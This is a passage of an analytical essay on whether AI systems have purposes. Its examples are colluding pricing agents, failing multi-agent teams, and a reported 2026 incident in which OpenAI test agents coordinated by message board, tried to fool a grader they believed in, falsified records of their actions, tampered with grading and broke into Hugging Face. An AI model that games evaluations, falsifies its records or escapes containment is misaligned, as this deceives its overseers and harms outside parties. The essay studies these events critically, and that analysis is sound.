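The three-seller results come from only six runs per model and vary widely, so the exact order of the models matters less than the split between them. The other three open models that Lee and Park tested with two sellers also earned less than competitive profits. The Llama sellers competed so hard that their customers got a bargain. Few people would conclude that those sellers' purpose was to help customers, and we should be just as cautious about inferring a purpose when customers overpaid.

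How a firm uses a model also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products. When language models chose a price every period from a raw record that included the rival's prices, they could keep prices high. When both sellers' models instead gave a range of prices with a probability for each, every 25 periods and from a summary of past results, the sellers moved towards the competitive price. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

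Bichler and colleagues also found that standard learning algorithms mostly compete. After ten million periods, prices had reached the competitive region in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB. But two UCB sellers stayed near the highest price allowed.

### What the purpose predicts

The claim "The purpose of this pair of sellers is high prices" is useful if it predicts what they will do after something changes. For a trained pair of Q-learning programs, it correctly predicts that prices will recover from a forced cut. If compensating for disturbances counts as having a goal, high prices are a goal of the pair, though perhaps only in the thin sense that the marble's goal is the bottom of the bowl.

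The prediction fails if someone gives the programs new partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the programs from learning and paired each with a program from another run. Each program came from a pair that had kept prices high, but with the new partners the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. So even if high prices are the pair's goal, they needn't be the goal of either program.

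Calvano and colleagues had tried the same exchange in 2020 but let the programs keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20, then rose again, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original training took. The maxim therefore works better if the system includes the learning process as well as the two finished strategies. A regulator who wants to break up a pair by changing one seller's software needs to know whether the new pair will keep learning.

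Saying that the purpose of language-model sellers is to keep prices high is a reasonable guide to what they will do in another run with the same model, instructions and market. It is a poor guide to what happens when a firm changes the model or the way it uses the model, and a third seller can considerably weaken the tendency to keep prices high. An observer can predict more from the description "These sellers aim at profit, and some of them worry about price wars", because it suggests that instructions about undercutting will lower prices.

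If an observer has seen only a year of high prices, calling them the system's purpose just restates the observation and doesn't help anyone choose a remedy. Making the sellers explore more may bring prices down if they have never discovered that undercutting is profitable, but if they punish price cuts, it may teach them to do so more reliably. As Calvano and colleagues pointed out, a competition authority could demand the firms' programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which it can't do with human managers. It could force a price cut, force a price rise and pair the programs with different competitors before deciding what keeps prices high.

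## What does the maxim reveal and miss in the failures and incidents of AI agent teams?

Pricing agents that keep prices high make money for their owners, but teams of language models built to write software or solve problems often fail outright. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular systems of this kind in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and found failure rates between 41 and 86.7 per cent.

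The researchers collected 1,642 traces, which are written records of what the agents in a run said and did. Human experts studied 150 traces closely and listed 14 types of failure. To check that the types were clear enough to use, the researchers measured the experts' agreement with kappa, a score on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts scored 0.88, which means they agreed on 94 per cent of the labels if they would have agreed on half by chance. A language model then labelled more traces than people could have managed, and its kappa against the experts was 0.77.

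The 14 types of failure fall into three groups. Some come from the system's design, as when agents ignore the task description or don't know when to stop. Others arise between agents, as when one ignores what another told it. The rest are checking failures, where a team hands in a result that nobody has properly verified.

On the definitional reading, a team that fails at 87 of every 100 tasks has the purpose of failing that often. Cemri and colleagues tried to improve some of the teams, for example with clearer instructions, and the largest gain was 15.6 percentage points. Someone who accepts the definitional reading can't call this a partial repair, because that reading doesn't allow for malfunctions.

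The gain is also weak evidence about the team's goals. If failure were the goal, we would expect something in the team to push the failure rate back up after the researchers made their changes, and nothing did. But most of the failures remained, and we can't tell from a small gain whether the tasks were too hard for these models or the changes were poor.

### What the traces reveal

The descriptive reading is much more useful here. A developer can't tell from a failure rate what to fix, but may find in a trace that the agent responsible for checking a program never ran it.

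*MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system that first asks a language model to recruit a team by listing a set number of agents in an exact format. With one fairly small model, format errors that prevented any final answer made up 57 per cent of the failures on a mathematics benchmark and 53 per cent on a general knowledge benchmark. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the team was bad at mathematics, and no one could have discovered the formatting problem from the scores or the stated purpose. *MASLab* picked this case because it was an outlier, so other teams probably lose less to formatting.

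How developers arrange a team may also make some failures more likely than others. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams that estimate the probability of future events. In one case, agents criticised one another's forecasts until the minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in a chain, and the last ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The paper suggests that one could predict a team's likely failure from its design. Three case studies are too few to establish this, but the idea is good because it explains a persistent failure without supposing that any agent wanted a bad forecast.

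An observer needs more than one run to call an outcome persistent. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) studies teams that learn how to organise themselves. It reports three runs for each setting because the same method can settle on different arrangements in different training runs.

However, the descriptive reading still needs the stated purpose. One of the 14 types is "Disobeyed the task specification", and nobody can apply that label without a specification. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) recommends judging the effects of interacting agents at the level of the whole, in light of the goal of the wider system of people and machines. This is sensible because accidents can arise from interactions between components that each work as designed, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out. But somebody has to supply the goal before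 anyone can judge the effects against it.

The labels also depend on the system boundary. Cemri and colleagues' agents worked together on a single task. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that work for different people and hold private information. Some of the 14 types, such as losing a shared conversation history, can't occur there, and others change meaning when the question is whether an agent served the person it works for. For example, if a buyer's agent is negotiating with a seller's agent over a car, it may not reveal the most the buyer would pay. That is withholding information from a teammate if the system is the two agents, but it is part of the agent's job if the system is the buyer and her agent.

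### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages. A large group then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

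The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

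The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible, and asked for ideas. It was probably right. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those tasks are 22 per cent of the benchmark, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This suggests agents mostly turned to the board when stuck.

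Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the intended flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that a scorer would read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had got the flag another way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

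Instead, the agents spent days trying to get round the check. They worked on replacing the programs they had to attack with easier ones, falsifying the records of their own actions, and tampering with the grading. METR found that these projects led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked.

METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. Of these, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 66 in access or credentials that might be useful more generally. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. Most had several reasons, so METR also asked for each agent's main one. This was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR warns that these two motives were often hard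 to tell apart, since a record of another run might contain a solution, a clue about scoring, or both.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on attempts to look up solutions, which it names as a primary driver. It treats the worry about the scorer as a reason agents kept going when they already had the flag. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test by cheating.

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the models' actions a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the evaluation. The break-in was a byproduct from OpenAI's point of view, because OpenAI had not asked for it, but the word is misleading if it suggests a side effect that the agents did not intend. By Bratman's criteria, the agents intended the break-in as a means. They had to work out how to achieve it, they divided the work, and they changed their approach when blocked.

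### If the agents had known the scoring rules

The stated task, the outcome and the aim METR inferred lead to different predictions of what the agents would have done if OpenAI had told them how it scored the runs. OpenAI could have announced its real rules, which counted only the flag, or it could have adopted and announced the rules the agents feared, which also counted the route to the flag. The table gives each description's prediction for an agent that has an impossible task, already has the flag and has joined the attack. The last row adds the aim that seems to lie behind the one METR inferred.

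| Description of the aim | Only the flag counts | The route counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Stated task: use the given flaw to get the flag | Works on the flaw | Works on the flaw |
| Outcome: break into Hugging Face | Continues the break-in | Continues the break-in |
| Aim METR inferred: learn how OpenAI scores the runs | Stops searching | Stops searching |
| Aim behind it: pass the test | Hands in the flag | Looks for a way to fool the check |

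The agents had abandoned the stated task by the time they attacked Hugging Face, so that task is a poor guide to what they would do next. The maxim, applied to the outcome, predicts that they would keep breaking in even after losing their main reason to. The last two descriptions both predict that the real rules would have ended most of the attack, but they disagree about the effect of the feared rules. The last row seems more likely to be right about those, because the agents were already acting as if the check existed and put a lot of work into fooling it, not just into finding out about it.

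Some agents might not have stopped. A quarter of the 100 joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work, and these agents might have continued until someone cancelled the assignment. But OpenAI might not have needed to tell every agent the rules. Agents shared discoveries freely, so one that learned the rules would probably have posted them, though the others would have had to believe it.

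OpenAI didn't run this test, and the closest events are hard to interpret. One agent, PHASEONE[big], had sent hundreds of assignments to others. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. When other agents looked and found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, as one would expect if the break-in was only a means. But METR's record of that agent ends shortly afterwards, so it may simply have run out of time. The attack as a whole also faded after turning up nothing useful about the scorer. But at about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators, so nobody can tell how much of the decline came from the failure to find anything useful.

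The agents' behavior before the attack is better evidence. They had tried several different ways to get past the supposed check, and hundreds of them switched to Hugging Face within hours when it began to look promising. Russell took this kind of flexibility as a sign of a goal. Hugging Face was one means to that goal, but an observer who started watching on 11 July could easily have mistaken it for the goal itself.

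### One system or 1,200?

The agents were separate runs with different tasks, and OpenAI hadn't put them in a team, although the discussion so far has treated them as a group with an aim. Whether they formed one system with one purpose depends on where an observer draws the boundary.

The purpose a system has under the maxim depends on which agents the observer counts as part of it. If the system is every agent OpenAI launched for the evaluation, breaking into Hugging Face is not what it does, because well over nine in ten of those agents never used the main board. If the system is the 1,200 agents on the board, the attack was the largest of several projects, and about 500 of the agents took no part in it. If the system is the 700 attackers, the attack is bound to be its purpose, because the observer chose the members for taking part in it.

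A boundary that an observer could have drawn before the attack is more informative. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them joined it. Agents that were present therefore behaved very much alike, and many of the 500 that stayed out had probably stopped running before the attack began or hadn't yet arrived.

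They were also organised. When it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work traceable to it. Agents agreed on words such as HOLD and VETO for controlling shared equipment. One agent wanted to email a dataset's owner but first asked for permission on the board, and it dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it.

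At other times the agents' organisation broke down. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. OpenAI quotes a complaint that agents kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause. It concludes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion would count the group as one agent if treating it as one led to correct predictions, including after an intervention. Most of the evidence doesn't help decide whether the group meets this criterion, because finding a way past the scorer would have helped each agent as well as the group. An agent's interests differed from the group's only where it had to risk its own task for the others.

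Some agents did take such risks. METR describes experiments in which agents left a script running to report on the scorer to the board after their own run had ended, when they could no longer benefit. A fault in the script could have made them fail. Others tried to crash the program they had to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. One agent with a lot of time left hesitated to give up its run, but agreed after reasoning, "own utility maybe already near zero."

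That reasoning makes the sacrifice look smaller. The agents that organised these experiments often looked for volunteers that had little time left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts still had a good chance of passing, by its own estimate. It set up an ambitious version, decided the risk to its task was too high, and deleted the script minutes before handing in its work. Agents with little to lose would behave the same way whether they cared about the group a lot or only a little. To find out how much they cared, someone would have to offer a volunteer a guaranteed pass and see whether it still took the risk.

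Another event looks at first like a perturbation test of the whole group, because the outcome came back after a disturbance, as the temperature does in a room with a thermostat. Agents had been leaving one another notes in OpenAI's systems since May. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the notes. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had created new message boards by a different method.

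But these were new runs, and no group was defending its board. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had started a smaller one about five hours earlier. METR also found that two agents had independently invented mailboxes within about five hours of each other. When many copies of one model face the same difficulty with the same tools, they are likely to think of the same solution, even if they have no connection to one another. OpenAI adds that the internal model had trained while the earlier board was in use. The model's training may therefore have led it to rebuild the board. If so, the system with a lasting tendency to build message boards includes the training process, and that system was still there after every agent from June had stopped.

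The boundary could also include OpenAI, whose stated purpose was to measure what its models could do. Someone who prefers the motive reading would then ask whether anybody there wanted the break-in or chose to let it continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that the company didn't know about the breach until about a week afterwards, so the people in charge can't have accepted it before then.

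Some people at OpenAI knew about some of the events that led up to the attack. According to OpenAI, around late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Letting the tests go on despite knowing about a message board is evidence that they underestimated the danger, but not that they wanted agents to attack another company, which none of them seems to have expected.

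### Reading the agents' reasoning

METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Beer's observer of a black box has no such transcripts, and without them a careful observer could have reached the wrong conclusion.

Suppose an observer knew OpenAI's real scoring rules and could see everything the agents did, but none of their reasoning. The agents already had the flag, which was enough to pass, but they kept attacking Hugging Face, which did nothing for their scores. The observer might reasonably have concluded that they were not trying to pass the test and looked for another aim, such as gaining control of other companies' computers. The agents' reasoning shows that they believed in a check that did not exist, and, as with Alice's call at the poker table, an observer has to know the belief to understand the motive.

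The reasoning also makes it unlikely that the agents had misunderstood their instructions, as the team in the support-ticket example might have. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Many wrote that it was out of scope, and one of these added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents' reasoning also changes how we interpret their attempts to falsify records. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, agents made the record show a false result for something they did. In the cases METR saw, their reasoning about falsifying transcripts was always about fooling the automated scorer, although from outside the behaviour looks like an attempt to hide from the people running the test. METR did find a few weak signs elsewhere of agents trying to avoid human notice, such as harmless-sounding descriptions attached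 to malicious files.

This reverses the usual advice to trust what a system does over what it says. The agents falsified part of the record of their actions, though every falsification METR found was a small and obvious test. But they showed little interest in altering the record of their reasoning, and one seemed to assume that nobody was logging its thoughts. That is a reason to take the reasoning seriously, as one would a private memo.

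An agent's reasoning can't be taken at face value. In 13.2 per cent of the failures that Cemri and colleagues labelled, what an agent did failed to match its reasoning, though the agents were doing ordinary tasks and had nothing obvious to hide. An agent's reasoning can also be too vague to support a definite motive. METR found that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them, only a hope of finding something interesting. By assigning each agent a main motive, METR may have made some of them look more purposeful than they were.

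METR's method is a further source of doubt. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another time an agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice these mistakes for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and although METR noticed no specific lies, it could not rule out that the model gave a misleading picture. The investigators didn't have time to check the counts of motives closely. The figure of 97 in 100 could be off by a good deal without changing the conclusion that the scorer mattered to most of the agents. The split between 60 and 30 per cent is less secure, and the disagreement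 in emphasis between METR and OpenAI depends on it.

An experiment could settle more of this than further reading. Someone could restart the agent in a sealed copy of the environment, from the moment before it joined the attack, and replace its belief about the strict scorer with the real rules, much as Fish and colleagues edited their pricing agents' notes. If the agent then handed in the flag, the worry about the scorer in its reasoning was its real motive. If it still joined the attack, that worry was at most part of the explanation.

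METR has called for investigations that would do part of this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask how agents would have behaved under different circumstances, including whether they would have done something worse. That question was outside the scope of METR's own six days at OpenAI. The investigators couldn't run the internal research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for only about one attacker in twenty.

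## Whose purpose is it when AI agents do something nobody asked for?

Reporters at KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, noted that OpenAI told its models to hack but did not tell them to "leave the building". If the break-in at Hugging Face nevertheless served a purpose, there are four places to look for it.

| Whose purpose? | In the July incident | How an observer could find out |
|---|---|---|
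| The designer's | Measure how well the models attack software | Ask the staff and read their plans |
| The operator's, as given in the instructions | Get the flag by using the given flaw | Read the prompt |
| An individual agent's | Pass the test, in most cases | Read its reasoning, then change the scoring rules |
| The group's | Get past the scorer, if the group had a goal at all | Treat the group as one agent and see whether the predictions hold |

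The break-in is not in the table because the agents intended it only as a means. OpenAI was both designer and operator here, but these are often different organisations. For example, a developer may train a model to be generally helpful, and a letting agency may then instruct several copies of it to keep repair bills down. If tenants spend January without heating as a result, that may not have been anyone's purpose.

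Even the designer's purpose is hard to identify. In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, Reddy points out that an institution's founders may have had one vision and its current leaders another, while the staff pursue promotion, reform or a quiet life. He asks whether the system's purpose is then a "muddled average" that nobody holds. At a company that trains AI models, a researcher may want a high benchmark score, a security engineer may want a sealed test environment, and an executive may want to launch in October. Reddy allows an exception when one person has a lot of control, such as the chief executive of a small firm, because that person's goals shape what the firm does.

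Reddy would rather ask what a system reliably produces, what problem it solves, and what would be different without it. These questions work well for a bird's wings, which nobody designed, but they don't settle the July case. Without the agents, OpenAI would have known less about its models and Hugging Face would have had no intruders, and an observer would still have to choose which difference was the purpose. Reddy's point about conflicting goals is more useful here, because it implies that someone who claims "OpenAI wanted" a result should say who at OpenAI wanted it.

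### Imposed purposes and purposes of one's own

Reddy treats goals as mental states of individuals, which raises the question of whether an AI agent is an individual with purposes of its own. The philosopher Nicholas Shea takes up this question in "Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own", published in *Mind & Language*. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) argues that living things and AI agents both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that living things have purposes of their own while AI agents currently act for purposes somebody else has imposed on them.

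A bacterium swimming towards sugar is a simple case of a purpose that nobody assigned. Its ancestors survived because they reached sugar, and it will starve if it doesn't. A thermostat also keeps a room at a set temperature, but only because someone wanted the room warm.

Shea writes that purposes arise in nature "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour". His 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* suggests what this could mean. There he argues that for a system to have a function, it must produce an outcome robustly, in varied circumstances, and producing that outcome must help explain why the system still behaves that way. The explanation may involve natural selection, learning, or the organism's own survival. The bacterium meets both conditions, and the sugar it gets by swimming keeps it swimming. An AI agent may pursue a result just as flexibly, but the result doesn't feed or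 repair the agent, which runs for as long as someone pays for the computers.

This helps to explain why Shea denies that current AI systems have purposes of their own, even when they pursue goals that nobody wanted. The thermostat that slipped in its housing and held the room at 14 degrees had a goal its owner never chose, but it had no stake in that temperature and was carrying out its owner's purpose badly. OpenAI didn't want the July agents to cheat either, but it had set the test they were trying to pass.

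Their behaviour also fits Shea's view in that agents that hesitated to give up a run for the group seem to have been weighing their chances on the test. An agent that valued continuing for its own sake should have hesitated even when it expected to fail. This is suggestive at best, since agents with only minutes left had little time to protect.

One objection to Shea is that training keeps whatever behaviour earned a reward, much as natural selection keeps whatever helped a bacterium's ancestors. If a history of selection gives the bacterium a purpose of its own, it is not obvious why a history of training doesn't do the same for a model. Shea could answer that developers choose the reward and can change it, whereas nobody decided that bacteria should need sugar. That is a good answer for a model in a laboratory, but bred animals make the distinction between imposed purposes and an organism's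 own less clear. Farmers have bred dairy cows for milk, so a cow has an imposed purpose, but she also grazes and runs from dogs for purposes of her own. An AI system might likewise acquire purposes of its own while keeping the ones its developers gave it.

Shea thinks AI systems could come to have purposes of their own, and he sees "tiny hints" of this already. His account doesn't require a body made of cells. One can imagine agents that earn money from customers, rent their own computers and copy themselves when they earn enough. Behaviour that kept such agents running would spread whether or not any developer wanted it, so they would have the same loop as the bacterium. Shea stresses that people can instead choose to build more and more powerful tools while living things remain the only source of purposes.

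### Three agents and a refund

Shea's distinction doesn't settle whether a *group* of agents can have a goal. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a well-organised committee or company can itself be an agent. On their account, an agent must represent how things are, have motivations about how things should be, and be able to act on both.

Much of their case comes from a puzzle about voting. Suppose a shop has three AI agents decide on refunds by majority vote. A customer gets a refund if the product was faulty and was bought within the past year.

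| | Was it faulty? | Within a year? | Refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent follows the rule, but the team's majority votes break it, because most members agree that each condition for a refund is met and most also vote against the refund. To stay consistent, the team needs some procedure, such as voting only on the two conditions and then applying the rule. It would then pay a refund that two of its three members would have refused. An observer who tried to predict the decision by polling the members about the refund would get this case wrong, and would do better to treat the team as having a view of its own.

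Shea arrived at a similar requirement by studying single minds. In *Representation and Agency*, he argues that an agent needs mechanisms that stop it from undermining itself. In his example, a man at a buffet wants both food and his friends' respect, and may get neither if he weighs the two differently from one minute to the next. Shea adds that agents need such mechanisms more as their ways of choosing and controlling their behaviour become more complex.

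An observer of an AI team can look for these mechanisms. The refund team has one if it always settles conflicts by the same rule. The July agents' vetoes were the beginnings of one, but the agents also kept blocking their shared queue, which is the kind of self-defeating behaviour Shea has in mind. By this standard they were at best a partial group agent.

List extended the argument to machines in a 2021 paper, "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence". He noted that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people, and tentatively argued that AI systems, like companies, might under certain conditions be responsible for what they do. Shea and List can both be right, because List's conditions concern what an agent can do, not where its goals came from. A company's founders also impose a purpose on it, and courts still hold it responsible.

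However, a court can't fine 700 agents that stopped running in July or take their profits, as it could with a company. To deal with this problem, List suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to act as moral agents, or if some arrangement makes somebody else liable, or both. For agents like these, only the transfer of liability would give a victim someone to sue.

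### What the provider wrote down

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI products, defines purpose in nearly the opposite way to Beer's maxim. Under the Act, a system's "intended purpose" is "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is roughly the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. Officials determine the intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents.

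The reason for this is practical. A regulator has to decide which rules apply before anyone uses the product, when there is no behaviour to observe. For example, the Act treats a system intended for sorting job applications as high-risk, and its provider will have to meet stricter duties than the provider of a spelling checker. The definition also covers advertisements, so a company that advertises a product for hiring cannot rely on the manual alone if it warns against using the product to choose staff.

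The Act's second concept, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", limits a company's ability to write down a harmless purpose and ignore everything else its product might do. It covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A provider of a high-risk system will have to assess the risks of such misuse, warn about them in the instructions, and design human oversight with them in mind. It will also have to collect data on how the product performs after sale and use the data to look for further risks. At that stage the law follows something like the descriptive reading, since what the system does can add to the provider's duties, whatever purpose the provider stated.

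Foreseeable misuse widens the provider's duties but doesn't change the system's intended purpose. A job-application sorter that drives good candidates away still has the purpose of sorting applications, so an inspector can call it defective. The inspector couldn't do that under the definitional reading of the maxim, because driving candidates away would count as part of the sorter's purpose.

The Act would have been little help with the July incident, because it largely exempts testing done before a product reaches the market. "Misuse" also suggests a person using a system wrongly, and nobody used the July agents to attack Hugging Face. The reference to interaction with other AI systems fits the incident better, because the agents did together what none of them seems to have set out to do alone.

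### Who disappears when a model "goes rogue"

Critics can use the maxim to stop a company from answering every complaint by citing its good intentions. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did something similar when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), his lawyers allege that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, it is a weak reply for OpenAI to repeat that it meant to keep the agents isolated.

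The maxim can also work in the company's favour. Saying that the purpose of the swarm was to break into Hugging Face treats the agents as the whole system and leaves OpenAI out. Salvaggio (2026), in *The System From Nowhere*, objects to newspaper headlines for the same reason. The New York Times and The Washington Post both reported that OpenAI's models "went rogue", which he says leaves out the people who removed the models' cybersecurity blocks and tested them on a machine with a live network connection. He also criticises them for acting surprised when a model they had trained to find exploits found them.

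He widens the boundary of the system to include the people who build and deploy the models. He thinks the story then looks less like science fiction and more like incompetence, which he blames on an industry that prizes speed. This is better than the headlines, but his account of the test is a little unfair, because OpenAI had put controls between the agents and the internet, and the agents got past them.

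If the system includes OpenAI as well as its agents, and that system attacked Hugging Face, then the maxim, read as a definition, implies that OpenAI's purpose was to attack Hugging Face. Salvaggio doesn't claim that. He attributes the attack to incompetence, which means failing to do what one was trying to do, so his explanation requires a difference between what OpenAI aimed at and what happened.

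Salvaggio also says that the first question should be which human decisions led the model to act as it did, rather than why the model did it. He has the order right for assigning blame, but an engineer trying to prevent another attack needs both answers. A list of OpenAI's decisions would not have revealed the agents' false belief about the scorer. Once the engineer knows about that belief, she can trace it to a decision, since OpenAI could have told the agents how it scored the runs.

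### Foreseeable without being wanted

Lawyers for California Attorney General Bonta also reject talk of rogue machines. In their *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, they say the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. They allege that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models, and that it "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

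None of this requires anyone at OpenAI to have wanted the attack. The lawyers' claim is about what OpenAI was willing to risk. They blame an internal culture that, according to Bonta's statement in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The suit relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company, take any profits it made from the alleged violations, and impose a $2,500 penalty on each defendant for each violation.

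An old American case about a barge shows how responsibility can work without an aim. In January 1944 the *Anna C* came loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. When the case reached the appeal court in 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner's duty depends on three quantities, and that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

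B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Nothing in the formula refers to what the owner wanted.

Suppose a laboratory could seal its test network for $300,000, and a breakout would do $10 million of damage. If staff reasonably estimate the chance of a breakout at 1 per cent, the expected loss is $100,000, and by Hand's formula they may leave the network as it is. Then they learn that agents have already reached the internet, and the reasonable estimate rises to 5 per cent. The expected loss is now $500,000, so leaving the network unsealed is negligent, although nobody's aims have changed. California didn't sue for negligence, but the warning signs matter to its argument in much the same way.

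The formula also covers people who never thought about the danger. A result is *foreseeable* if a reasonably careful person in the same position would have expected it, even if nobody actually did. The OpenAI staff who saw agents using message boards in May and June apparently didn't foresee the attack, but that is a poor answer to Bonta's lawyers, who treat OpenAI's ignorance as part of the complaint. They say the company's failure to notice the attack until Hugging Face told it revealed "alarming gaps" in its monitoring.

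The lawyers say in the complaint both that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was predictable. These claims can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The owner of a bad-tempered dog may not know whom it will bite, or when, and still have good reason to keep it on a lead. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that its agents would go to Hugging Face for clues about a scorer. Whether it should have expected them to attack something outside the test depends on what its staff already knew, and the court will need their messages from May and June to establish that.

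OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out his company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He added that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. His first point may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it could weaken OpenAI's defence. If the other laboratories had identified the problem before July, a careful company would have known about it too. If they identified it only afterwards, the reply would weaken the defence less. In August, OpenAI wrote that its models can exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient, as quoted in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). After that warning, OpenAI would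 find it much harder to call a second attack of this kind unforeseeable, even if its staff wanted neither attack.
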